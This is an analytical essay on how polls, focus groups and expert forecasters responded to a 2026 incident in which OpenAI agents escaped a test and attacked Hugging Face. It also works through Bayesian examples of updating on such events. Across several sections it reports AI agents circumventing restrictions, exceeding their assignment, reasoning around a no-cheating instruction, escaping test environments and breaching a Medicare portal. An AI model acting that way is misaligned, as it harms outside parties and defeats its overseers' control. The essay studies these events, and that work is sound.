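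The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has an almost clean baseline. It surveyed 1,320 people from 16 June to 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI's announcement, and included some questions it had also asked in February and March. Asking those questions again would show whether opinion had changed faster since July than before.

### Questions that were new in September

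In the autumn, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The press release linked the poll to recent warnings about rogue AI agents, but it compares results with March only for the question about daily life. It therefore doesn't show whether concern about human survival was lower before the incident.

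An earlier YouGov poll, which ended on 1 June, gives a much lower number, but only because its question was different. In that poll, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. People are far more likely to be somewhat concerned about a possibility than to agree that it is certain, so the 51-point gap between the two polls is not evidence of a rise in concern.

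Other September polls also have no earlier reading to compare them with. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

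Quinnipiac also asked people what worried them more, and 52% said humans using AI to do harm, while 33% said autonomous AI agents doing harm. The poll followed two months of news about agents acting without human direction, so the result suggests that the incident had not become most people's main picture of AI risk. The 33% may still be a sharp increase, but there is no earlier measurement to compare it with.

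Many Americans already expected to lose control of AI before 2026. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports an August 2025 poll in which 67% said that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. The Hugging Face incident was an example of what these respondents had predicted. Some of them may have become more certain without changing their answer, and a yes-or-no poll question would not detect that.

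### Worry that was already rising

Several reports published around the time of the incident show growing concern, but most of the growth came earlier. Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year before but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Semafor was reporting the results by 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement. Pollsters need time to collect, weight and write up their data, so Gallup probably questioned most or all of its respondents before the incident.

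The share of Americans worried about increased use of AI also rose before July. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos figure of 73% in June, up from 68% in 2023. Without these earlier readings, a pollster who first asked the question in August might have attributed the worry to the incident.

Over longer periods, opinion has split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. The Rutgers surveys found that Democrats' confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican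 between those surveys, and that change is a more likely cause of these shifts than any single incident. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and voters often adopt their party's position on subjects they know little about.

One poll may show a real increase in concern in the autumn. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey of 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This is the best evidence that opinion moved after the August reports. However, the interviews took place only days after company leaders had called for a slowdown, and a single poll cannot show whether the reports or those calls had more effect.

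### What people thought once they heard the story

The closest evidence on how many people knew about the incident comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Engagious, a research firm, held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their moment-to-moment response as they listen to a message. Engagious wanted to find a convincing way to argue for safety rules.

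The script for the July groups used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported the six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Engagious then replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, which had what the firm called a "sizable persuasive effect" in the August groups. Risks that the first groups had dismissed as speculation seemed plausible to the August participants, and many were horrified. They compared the story to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Most had not heard of the incident before they arrived, although OpenAI had announced its role more than three weeks earlier.

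These groups can't show how big the effect was. Engagious published no participant numbers or dial scores, and there were no groups for people in the political middle. Engagious also changed several parts of the script at once, dropping an argument that AI makes people less intelligent, adding one that AI is dehumanising, and admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes may have made the rest of the message more convincing. A better test would randomly assign people to hear the August script with or without the incident.

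The estimate of awareness is rough too. If 32 people had attended the August groups and 60% of them had never heard of the incident, the margin of error would be about 17 points even for a random sample, and focus group volunteers are not a random sample. Still, low awareness is a plausible explanation for the flat polls. If 40% of adults had heard about the incident by late July, and one in ten of those had switched to saying that AI was advancing too quickly, the share saying so would have risen by four points, which is less than the margin of error for the difference between the two YouGov polls.

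Public awareness of the Tempe crash, at 60% within two weeks, seems to have been much higher than awareness of the Hugging Face incident. The crash killed someone on an ordinary street and was caught on video, whereas the Hugging Face incident took place on servers and injured nobody. It clearly got the attention of people who work on AI, but perhaps not of most voters.

A talk can have a similar effect without any incident. At the Harvard lecture, the audience's median estimate of the risk that AI could destroy humanity rose from 50% to 70%, much more than the average did. The median is the middle person's estimate, so it can jump when a modest number of people near the middle change their answers.

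The Harvard audience and the August focus groups both gave their full attention to an argument designed to persuade them. Some of the change Engagious measured may therefore have come from hearing a well-made case, whatever example it used. The July groups are evidence against this, because they also heard a prepared case and the executives' warnings did not persuade the conservatives among them. A concrete event may matter most to people who distrust the messenger. Neither study contacted its participants again months later, so neither shows how long the change lasted.

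### Other news in the same months

Other events besides the Hugging Face attack could also have made Americans more worried. Axios reported that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. More than 100 companies then signed an open letter warning of AI-powered cyberattacks. In September a resignation post went viral, and the leaders of companies that build the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

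A call from industry leaders may have worried people more than the August reports did. Someone who had never heard of Hugging Face could easily have seen Sam Altman or Dario Amodei on the news, and warnings from people who profit from a technology are unusual. But the effect may have been limited, since conservatives in Engagious's July focus groups were unmoved by such warnings.

Meanwhile, candidates in the midterm elections campaigned on data centres and jobs. Opposition to data centres was already high before the attack. In the YouGov poll from around the start of June, 60% opposed building one in their community, and 48% thought new ones were bad for the country. Jobs are a more immediate concern for many people than rogue agents. Ortutay and Sanders quoted Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose greatest concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own.

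Almost all of this news should have increased worry, which makes the flat result in Quinnipiac's September poll more surprising. If the incident had also raised worry by several points, the total would have been clearly higher than in March. Growing use of AI may have offset the effect of the news. Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and useful experience may reassure people, as it seems to have done for drivers with Level 2 automation. But 48% of daily users were worried about AI, about the same share as among all adults, so experience alone doesn't adequately explain the result.

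The more likely explanation is that Quinnipiac asks about a different kind of concern, harm in people's daily lives. An attack on a company that most Americans have never used has little effect on their daily lives. Someone could become much more worried about autonomous agents and still expect AI to help with homework and email.

To measure the effect of the August reports, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question about losing control of AI twice, in late July and in the first half of September, before the leaders' statements. Without those polls, we cannot distinguish people who ignored the new findings from people who never came across them.

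### The Medicare breach in Australia

In a separate incident in June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not find out until September. In November Information Age reported that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning stricter rules for AI.

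The Medicare breach would have felt more personal to most Australians than an attack on a software platform, because nearly everyone in Australia uses Medicare. The psychometric studies also suggest that people are more frightened by risks they didn't choose to be exposed to, and nobody with a Medicare record chose to expose it to an AI agent. Both are reasons to expect a larger reaction in Australia than in the United States.

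The breach could not have changed Australian opinion between June and September, because the public did not yet know about it, but it could have done so just after the disclosure. Testing this would require Australian polls with the same question before and after the disclosure. The result would still include the effect of the three-month silence, which may have angered people more than the breach did.

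### Bills and subpoenas

US officials reacted within days. By 24 July, members of both parties in Congress were supporting a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or restrict AI systems that had escaped control. According to *Что думают американцы о лидерстве в ИИ-гонке* (2026), from the Russian news agency АПН, the conditions for such an order include at least 10 deaths or more than $100 million in economic damage. The Hugging Face incident killed nobody, so it would not have met the death threshold.

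The bill's sponsors had probably been working on it before the incident, since three days is very little time to agree on such specific thresholds. That would fit Birkland's account of focusing events. The date alone does not show that the incident prompted the bill.

In the week of the August reports, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a commentary from around that time, argued that nothing about the incident was particularly new and that people had ignored nearly all of the similar signs since the previous November. If so, an AI system's actions alone don't explain why some incidents lead to subpoenas and others don't. The Hugging Face attack also had an outside victim that went public and a well-known company that admitted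 responsibility.

Voters already supported AI regulation before the incident. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, found that mandatory safety and security standards were more popular than every alternative it offered. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its wording should be treated with care, but other pollsters found similar views. In August 2025, 68% of Americans told Ipsos that the government should regulate AI to protect public safety. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, and 25% wanted as little as possible.

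The incident may have given politicians a reason to act on a preference that voters already held. Many voters can support a rule without caring much about it, and legislators often ignore such support until an event gives them a deadline and someone to blame. If that happened here, polls would show almost no change in opinion while bills and subpoenas increased, which is roughly what happened between June and September.

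## Do experts respond differently from the public?

Polls barely moved after the Hugging Face incident, perhaps because most Americans had not heard of it. That explanation can't apply to people who study AI or forecast its risks for a living. Some of them say the incident changed their minds. But most of the systematic evidence on experts predates it, and suggests that experts, like the public, interpret accidents through the views they already hold and revise their forecasts only slightly.

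### One breakdown, two lessons

Plous (1991), in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, gave supporters and opponents of a technology the same account of a breakdown. Supporters concluded that the safeguards had worked, while opponents focused on the fact that it had failed at all. Americans had divided in much the same way over Three Mile Island, but they had followed different news. Plous's readers all had the same text, so their split must have come from differences among them. Those may include how much they knew about the technology as well as their opinions of it.

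When a safeguard stops a fault, people can correctly conclude both that such faults occur and that the safeguard can catch one. People who already assumed that machines fail learn mainly about the safeguard, while those who assumed this machine wouldn't fail learn mainly about the fault. After the Hugging Face incident, an optimist could point out that the victim noticed the attack and defended itself, and a pessimist could note that OpenAI took days to realise its own models were responsible.

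Later work on near misses, where luck helps to prevent a failure, tested people with professional experience. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one who failed. They judged the manager by the outcome, although the near miss could easily have been a failure.

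In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by separating the risk people feel from the risk they calculate. The near miss made the danger feel smaller, but participants did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Surveys of experts could miss this kind of change, because a forecaster could give the same number before and after an incident and still behave differently.

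*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. It tested decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. The pattern held across groups with different amounts of real expertise in the hazard, so expertise doesn't seem to protect people from this effect.

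The Hugging Face incident only partly fits this research. The attack succeeded, so people would see it as a near miss only if they picture a worse outcome, such as agents disrupting a hospital, and think luck helped prevent it. Many sceptics would deny that anything worse was close, because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test.

### How little argument moved forecasters

Before the incident, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had twice tried, on a large scale, to get informed people to change each other's minds about AI. It compared specialists with superforecasters, generalists who have proved unusually accurate at predicting events over a year or two.

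*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the first attempt, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate predictions and for explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

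Critics suggested that the participants had not engaged with each other enough, or that nobody had put the case for AI risk well. FRI therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and had regular video calls with someone from the other side. At the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

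The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Rosenberg and colleagues picked people who disagreed strongly, so the groups don't represent experts in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, also recommended many of the concerned participants. But ignorance of the other side's case is unlikely to explain the result.

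The few changes that occurred often had little to do with the debate. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in research now looked more likely.

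Expert forecasts can move in the opposite direction to public worry. If an incident frightens the public into demanding safety rules, an expert who expects those rules to work should think catastrophe less likely. A fall in experts' estimates after July 2026 would therefore not necessarily mean that they had dismissed the incident.

### What the sceptics said would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would come by 2030 and change their views on the longer-term risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would probably narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

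Arithmetic partly explains this. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving above 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 1% who thinks a crux has a one-in-five chance of coming true. An informative crux might move this person to 3.4% if it comes true and 0.4% if it doesn't. Even at 3.4%, the sceptic would be far below the concerned group's 20%.

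In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. One reader suggested that the two sides differ because of the positions they have to defend. Sceptics can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, whereas the concerned group needs a longer argument to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against its argument.

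The Hugging Face incident should count as some evidence by the sceptics' own standard, because it was a real event in which agents got around restrictions and acted together without permission. It did not exactly match the METR question, which was about AI surviving and copying itself on the open internet, because the agents only broke out of a test.

Rosenberg and colleagues also foresaw that people would interpret this kind of evidence differently. Take a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous will tend to imagine that a "yes" means a system defied a powerful government, while someone who doesn't will tend to assume that the criteria were met only on a technicality. This matches Plous's result, except that here the two sides would disagree about what an event means before it has happened.

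The collaboration also asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AI would kill large numbers of people or do great damage. The concerned group thought existential catastrophe would be less likely if such events occurred, mostly because they expected leaders and the public to respond. In a separate FRI project, however, experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if a warning shot occurred. That question was about humans losing administrative control, not deaths or damage, and only four to six experts answered each of the project's questions.

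Both results can be reasonable. A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, which raises estimates of the risk, but it may also provoke safety measures, which lower them. Experts who are asked for one number have to combine the two effects. They may expect people to respond to deaths but not to a quieter loss of control. With so few forecasters, the difference may also be due to chance.

### A baseline from June 2026

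FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, about five weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

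Superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, but here they were slightly more likely to expect serious harm. Someone can consistently believe that AI will probably cause a disaster and almost certainly won't end humanity. The result suggests that many sceptics already expect accidents, and people can't learn much from an accident they expect. If someone thinks an event has a 70% chance, its occurrence can multiply their estimate of anything else by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. An extinction estimate of 0.38% could rise only to about 0.54%. If they gave the event a 35% chance, their estimate could grow at most about 2.9 times.

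They would learn more from an early event. Among forecasters who assumed such an event would happen, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face incident was a cyberattack, but it caused far less than $100 billion in damage and killed nobody, so most of these forecasters could treat it as a small example of something they already expected.

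Experts' fears also depended on how fast AI progresses. The median expert saw a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people by 2050 if progress was slow, and a 5% chance if it was rapid. An incident could therefore raise an expert's forecast by showing how capable the models are, even if it revealed nothing about their goals.

In the same wave, forecasters drew different conclusions from Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some, who expected an early restriction, took Anthropic's decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others, who expected a late one, argued that such voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary.

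Measuring how the incident affected experts would require asking the same panel the harm question again, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) said its next wave would cover the benefits of AI instead. An earlier repeated question gives a sense of how much the panel's views drift anyway. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 on how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using a scale that runs up to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

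Most of these people had barely changed their view of AI's importance over the previous nine months, despite fast progress in the field. The experts and superforecasters changed their views more than the public did, so if their forecasts rose later in 2026, after the incident, some of that rise might have happened without it.

In the spring survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Someone can expect both a major accident and a good outcome overall. Experts who expect both could be slower than the public to turn against AI after an accident, because they have already allowed for one.

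In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. One aim of the tournament, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well also differ in their long-term forecasts. Errors of five and ten years about mathematics don't settle which group is right about 2100, but they give both groups reason to be less confident.

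### Whether warning shots wake people up

Much of the expert debate about AI incidents concerns how other people will react to them. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity, partly because they expected frightening but limited accidents to persuade governments to adopt protective rules first. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that one of the main disagreements between their two groups was how well society will respond.

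The opposing view is that people will explain each incident away. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. He cited a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a waiting room. Of the students who sat there alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but no event that would make it socially acceptable to act on them.

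This argument is hard to test. If people ignore an incident, that supports it, and if they react strongly, its defenders can say the reaction was too weak. A fair test would define in advance what counts as a response, such as a binding law within a year.

Digital Spirits describes several cases that support Yudkowsky's side. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its coding tool to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages, but Congress held only one hearing in response, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, which attracted little attention in the United States. In April Anthropic disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that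 its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to.

Digital Spirits suggests that the Hugging Face incident got through to people because it made a good story and companies with authority said it mattered. This fits the Mexican case, which smaller security firms publicised, and the Mythos escape, which Anthropic mentioned only in passing. It fits the Chinese hacking case less well, since Anthropic announced that one prominently and the urgency was gone within a month. A company's authority may draw attention to an incident without producing a response. The explanation was also made after the fact, from a handful of cases. Technical novelty is another possible explanation, since OpenAI's models had done something new by exploiting a software flaw they discovered to reach a real company's systems.

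A company's admission could be the alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. Officials who had ignored earlier reports could act in August without looking foolish, because the developer itself had called the event unprecedented. This would help explain why the incident led to letters and subpoenas even though many of the same dangers were already documented.

Whether an incident can settle the argument depends partly on whether the two sides disagree about facts or values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that they differed mostly over causes and forecasts, which facts can in principle resolve, and less over values. But podcast guests tend to have firm public positions, and the months of discussion that FRI arranged did little to narrow the gap even between people who understood each other's arguments.

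### How people read July and August

Some people immediately dismissed the incident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes the replies he got on Bluesky in late July. Some called the attack a marketing stunt by a company that wanted its models to look powerful. Others said software has no intentions, so there was nothing to worry about beyond what the prompt had asked for. One said the models had learned such behaviour from hacker stories and science fiction.

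The columnist replied that a company gains little from showing that it can't control its product. He accepted that training data probably influences how models behave, but thought this made the problem worse, since a model that imitates stories about rogue AI can still do damage, whether or not it is sentient.

These were anonymous users, and he presumably chose the replies that struck him most, so the column can't show how common each argument was. But the replies resemble what Plous found, in that people who already thought AI was overhyped saw another example of hype.

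A stronger sceptical reading is that the test set-up failed, since OpenAI had asked the models to hack and left them a way out. The lesson would then concern computer security at one company, and better isolation would fix the problem. US officials accepted part of this reading but were not reassured. Digital Spirits quotes the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, who wrote on 3 August that the incident raised questions about how rigorously OpenAI "secures and monitors its testing environments". Fifteen Republican state attorneys general complained the same day that the company had let an experimental model loose without reasonable controls.

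The reports of 26 August gave both sides new evidence. The missed alerts, and the staff decision in June to let the test continue, supported the view that the company had run its tests badly. But many agents had recognised that attacking a real company was outside their assignment and carried on, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they only followed their prompt. A reader could accept every finding and still blame the company, the models, or both.

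The people with the most access to the evidence also revised their account as they worked. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who said the outside team's understanding of the agents' collective aims "shifted greatly" once it had a much more complete dataset, near the end of its work. The team had only three members and used OpenAI's Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to help it get through more than a million message board entries. OpenAI limited the period the team could study to 26 June to 13 July and did not give it access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents.

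Jackson and Ford found these limits more alarming than the details of the attack, because the company that lost control of the models also chose the investigators and what they could see. A sceptic could cite the same limits to argue that the findings are too provisional to justify a change of mind. Ajeya Cotra of METR, another investigator, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier documented cases of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes.

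The clearest account of a changed mind comes from someone who already worked for an organisation focused on AI safety. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer recalls that they once put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 15%, largely on instinct, and found it ridiculous that a model might break out of a laboratory during a test. After learning how the agents had worked together, they came to see a serious loss of control as the default path unless society responded. They were struck by an agent that reasoned its way around an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet. They also blame OpenAI's conduct and argue that only outside regulation will slow companies down.

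The writer says the vividness of the incident removed an emotional barrier, and that much of this had been obvious to others in the field for years. In Dillon and Tinsley's terms, the writer's felt risk had risen to match an argument they already found intellectually convincing. The availability heuristic would work this way on someone well informed. But the writer was also responding to new evidence, since the August findings described behaviour they had thought implausible, and the post gives no way to tell how much vividness and evidence each contributed. A reader replied that METR's report on Anthropic had had the same effect on them.

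People who changed their minds after reading the August reports have a reason to write about it, and readers whose views stayed the same usually don't. Such posts therefore show that some people close to the field revised their views, but not how many did.

The post also falls between the two sides of the warning-shot debate. The writer still expects politicians and the public to respond, and hopes this incident will prompt them to. But the writer once assumed society would have five to ten years to react, and now fears that laws could come too late even if the warning works.

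## How far should an incident move a reasonable person?

The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum changed their mind sharply after reading about one incident. Whether that was an overreaction depends on how strong the incident was as evidence. Polls can't settle this, because they only measure how much people changed their minds.

Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives a standard for how far an incident should move someone. It combines what the person believed beforehand with how strongly the new evidence favours one possibility over another. Two reasonable people can start from different beliefs, hear the same news and still end up far apart. Once they have judged the evidence, the rule determines how far each of them should move, and when a later finding should move them back. All the numbers in the two examples below are invented.

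### A fatal crash

Suppose someone wants to estimate how often a make of self-driving car kills people. Before any crash, they are as confident as if they had watched the cars drive 100 million miles and counted two deaths. Statisticians represent such a belief with a Gamma distribution, a curve that shows how probable different death rates are. To update it, they add the new deaths to the old ones and the new miles to the old ones. The new estimate is the total deaths divided by the total miles.

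The cars drive another 10 million miles and kill one person. The estimate becomes 3 deaths in 110 million miles, or about 2.7 per 100 million, up from 2.

If investigators then assign the car 30% of the cause, the crash counts as 0.3 of a death, and the estimate falls to 2.3 in 110 million miles, or about 2.1 per 100 million. If they assign it none, the estimate is 2 in 110 million, or about 1.8 per 100 million. That is lower than before the crash because the cars have now driven 10 million more miles without causing a death.

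Counting three-tenths of a death is exact if 30% is the probability that the car caused the death, but only a convention if 30% is the share of blame investigators assigned to the car. In the first case, the estimate should be a weighted average of 2.7 (if the car caused the death) and 1.8 (if it did not), with weights of 30% and 70%, which also comes to 2.1.

How far someone should move depends heavily on how much experience their starting belief is based on. A newcomer might also estimate 2 deaths per 100 million miles, but with only as much confidence as 0.2 deaths in 10 million miles would justify. The same crash would take the newcomer to 1.2 deaths in 20 million miles, or 6 per 100 million. An engineer whose belief is equivalent to 20 deaths in a billion miles would barely move, to about 2.08. Both responses are reasonable, but the newcomer should also respond much more strongly if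 investigators clear the car, dropping from 6 to 1. A large swing after a crash is therefore not by itself a sign of over-reaction, but it probably is if it persists after the car is fully cleared.

The same arithmetic shows how fast worry should reasonably fade when investigators do blame the car. The cars would have to drive another 40 million miles without a death to bring the estimate from 2.7 back to 2. Worry that disappears as soon as the news moves on has usually faded too fast. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes a similar pattern, in which the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then declines steadily as memories fade.

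Polls are a poor guide to whether people have moved too far, because a small change in someone's estimate can reverse their answer. Someone who thinks human drivers cause 2.5 deaths per 100 million miles would call self-driving cars safer if they put the cars' rate at 2.0, less safe at 2.7 and safer again at 2.1. If many Americans thought the two rates were close in early 2018, the 14-point rise in "less safe" answers after Tempe could have come from modest, reasonable changes in their estimates.

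### An AI system that escapes

Death rates don't help us judge an incident in which nobody died. The Hugging Face attack, for example, would add nothing to a count of deaths, but it may be strong evidence about what AI systems are like.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that such systems often escape control and an 80% chance that they seldom do. A given laboratory's chance of an escape in a given year is 5% if the systems often escape and 0.5% if they seldom do. This person then learns that a laboratory they were already watching has had an escape.

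The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Here that is 5% divided by 0.5%, or 10. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by this ratio, so odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25 to 1, become 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%.

Investigators then establish that the laboratory had switched the safeguards off. Even systems that seldom escape when safeguards are on might escape fairly often without them, so suppose the two chances for such a laboratory are 10% and 5%. The likelihood ratio is now only 2. This replaces the earlier 10 because it describes the same incident more accurately, so the right figure is 33%.

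| What the person knows | Likelihood ratio | Belief that such systems often escape |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 20% |
| An escape, as first reported | 10 | 71% |
| The safeguards were off | 2 | 33% |
| The safeguards were off, and staff had missed weeks of warnings | 6 | 60% |
| The escape never happened | 1 | 20% |

Someone who still says 71% after learning about the safeguards has ignored the finding, unless they have other evidence. Going all the way back to 20% is also a mistake, because an escape without safeguards is still somewhat more likely if the systems are hard to control.

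The fourth row shows how a finding can raise concern. Missed warnings mean that the system had been misbehaving for some time, so the incident was less unusual than it first appeared. If missed warnings are three times as likely when such systems often escape as when they don't, the ratio rises from 2 to 6. The Hugging Face reports came out in roughly this order. OpenAI announced in July that it had run the test with some safeguards off, and disclosed the missed signs five weeks later. A reader following this arithmetic should have been more worried at the end of August than at the end of July.

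Multiplying ratios is valid only when each piece of evidence is new. Someone who counted the same escape again when it returned to the headlines would multiply the odds by 10 twice and reach 96% from one event.

The ratios are judgements, and much of the honest disagreement is about them. A sceptic who thinks any software told to hack will hack could put the ratio near 1 and stay close to 20%. But the rule limits how freely people can choose. If an escape is ten times more likely under one hypothesis, a year without one is mild evidence for the other, and in this example it should lower the 20% to about 19.3%. Someone who treats every escape as proof of danger and every quiet year as meaningless, or does the reverse, isn't updating consistently.

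### Events people saw coming

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a single event should seldom change anyone's mind very much. His main example is whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He imagines someone equally confident in two theories, one putting the chance of a pandemic caused by a laboratory leak at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. The overall chance is about 21%. Proof that COVID-19 was a leak should raise the person's confidence in the first theory to 76% and the overall chance to 27.5%. Proof that it was not should lower the overall chance to about 20%.

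Alexander concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin question matters less than people think. The gap is small because both theories already allowed for leaks. For the same reason, the escape in the example above would have moved people much less if both hypotheses had made it likely. If the chances had been 90% and 60%, the ratio would have been 1.5, and belief would have risen only from 20% to 27%.

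He applies the same reasoning to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who had studied the record of smaller attacks could have expected an enormous one about every 50 years, settled on a level of protection, and kept to it afterwards. This is much harder for AI agents because in early 2026 there was hardly any record of escapes to project from. A reader of the Hugging Face reports therefore had more to learn than a reader of terrorism statistics.

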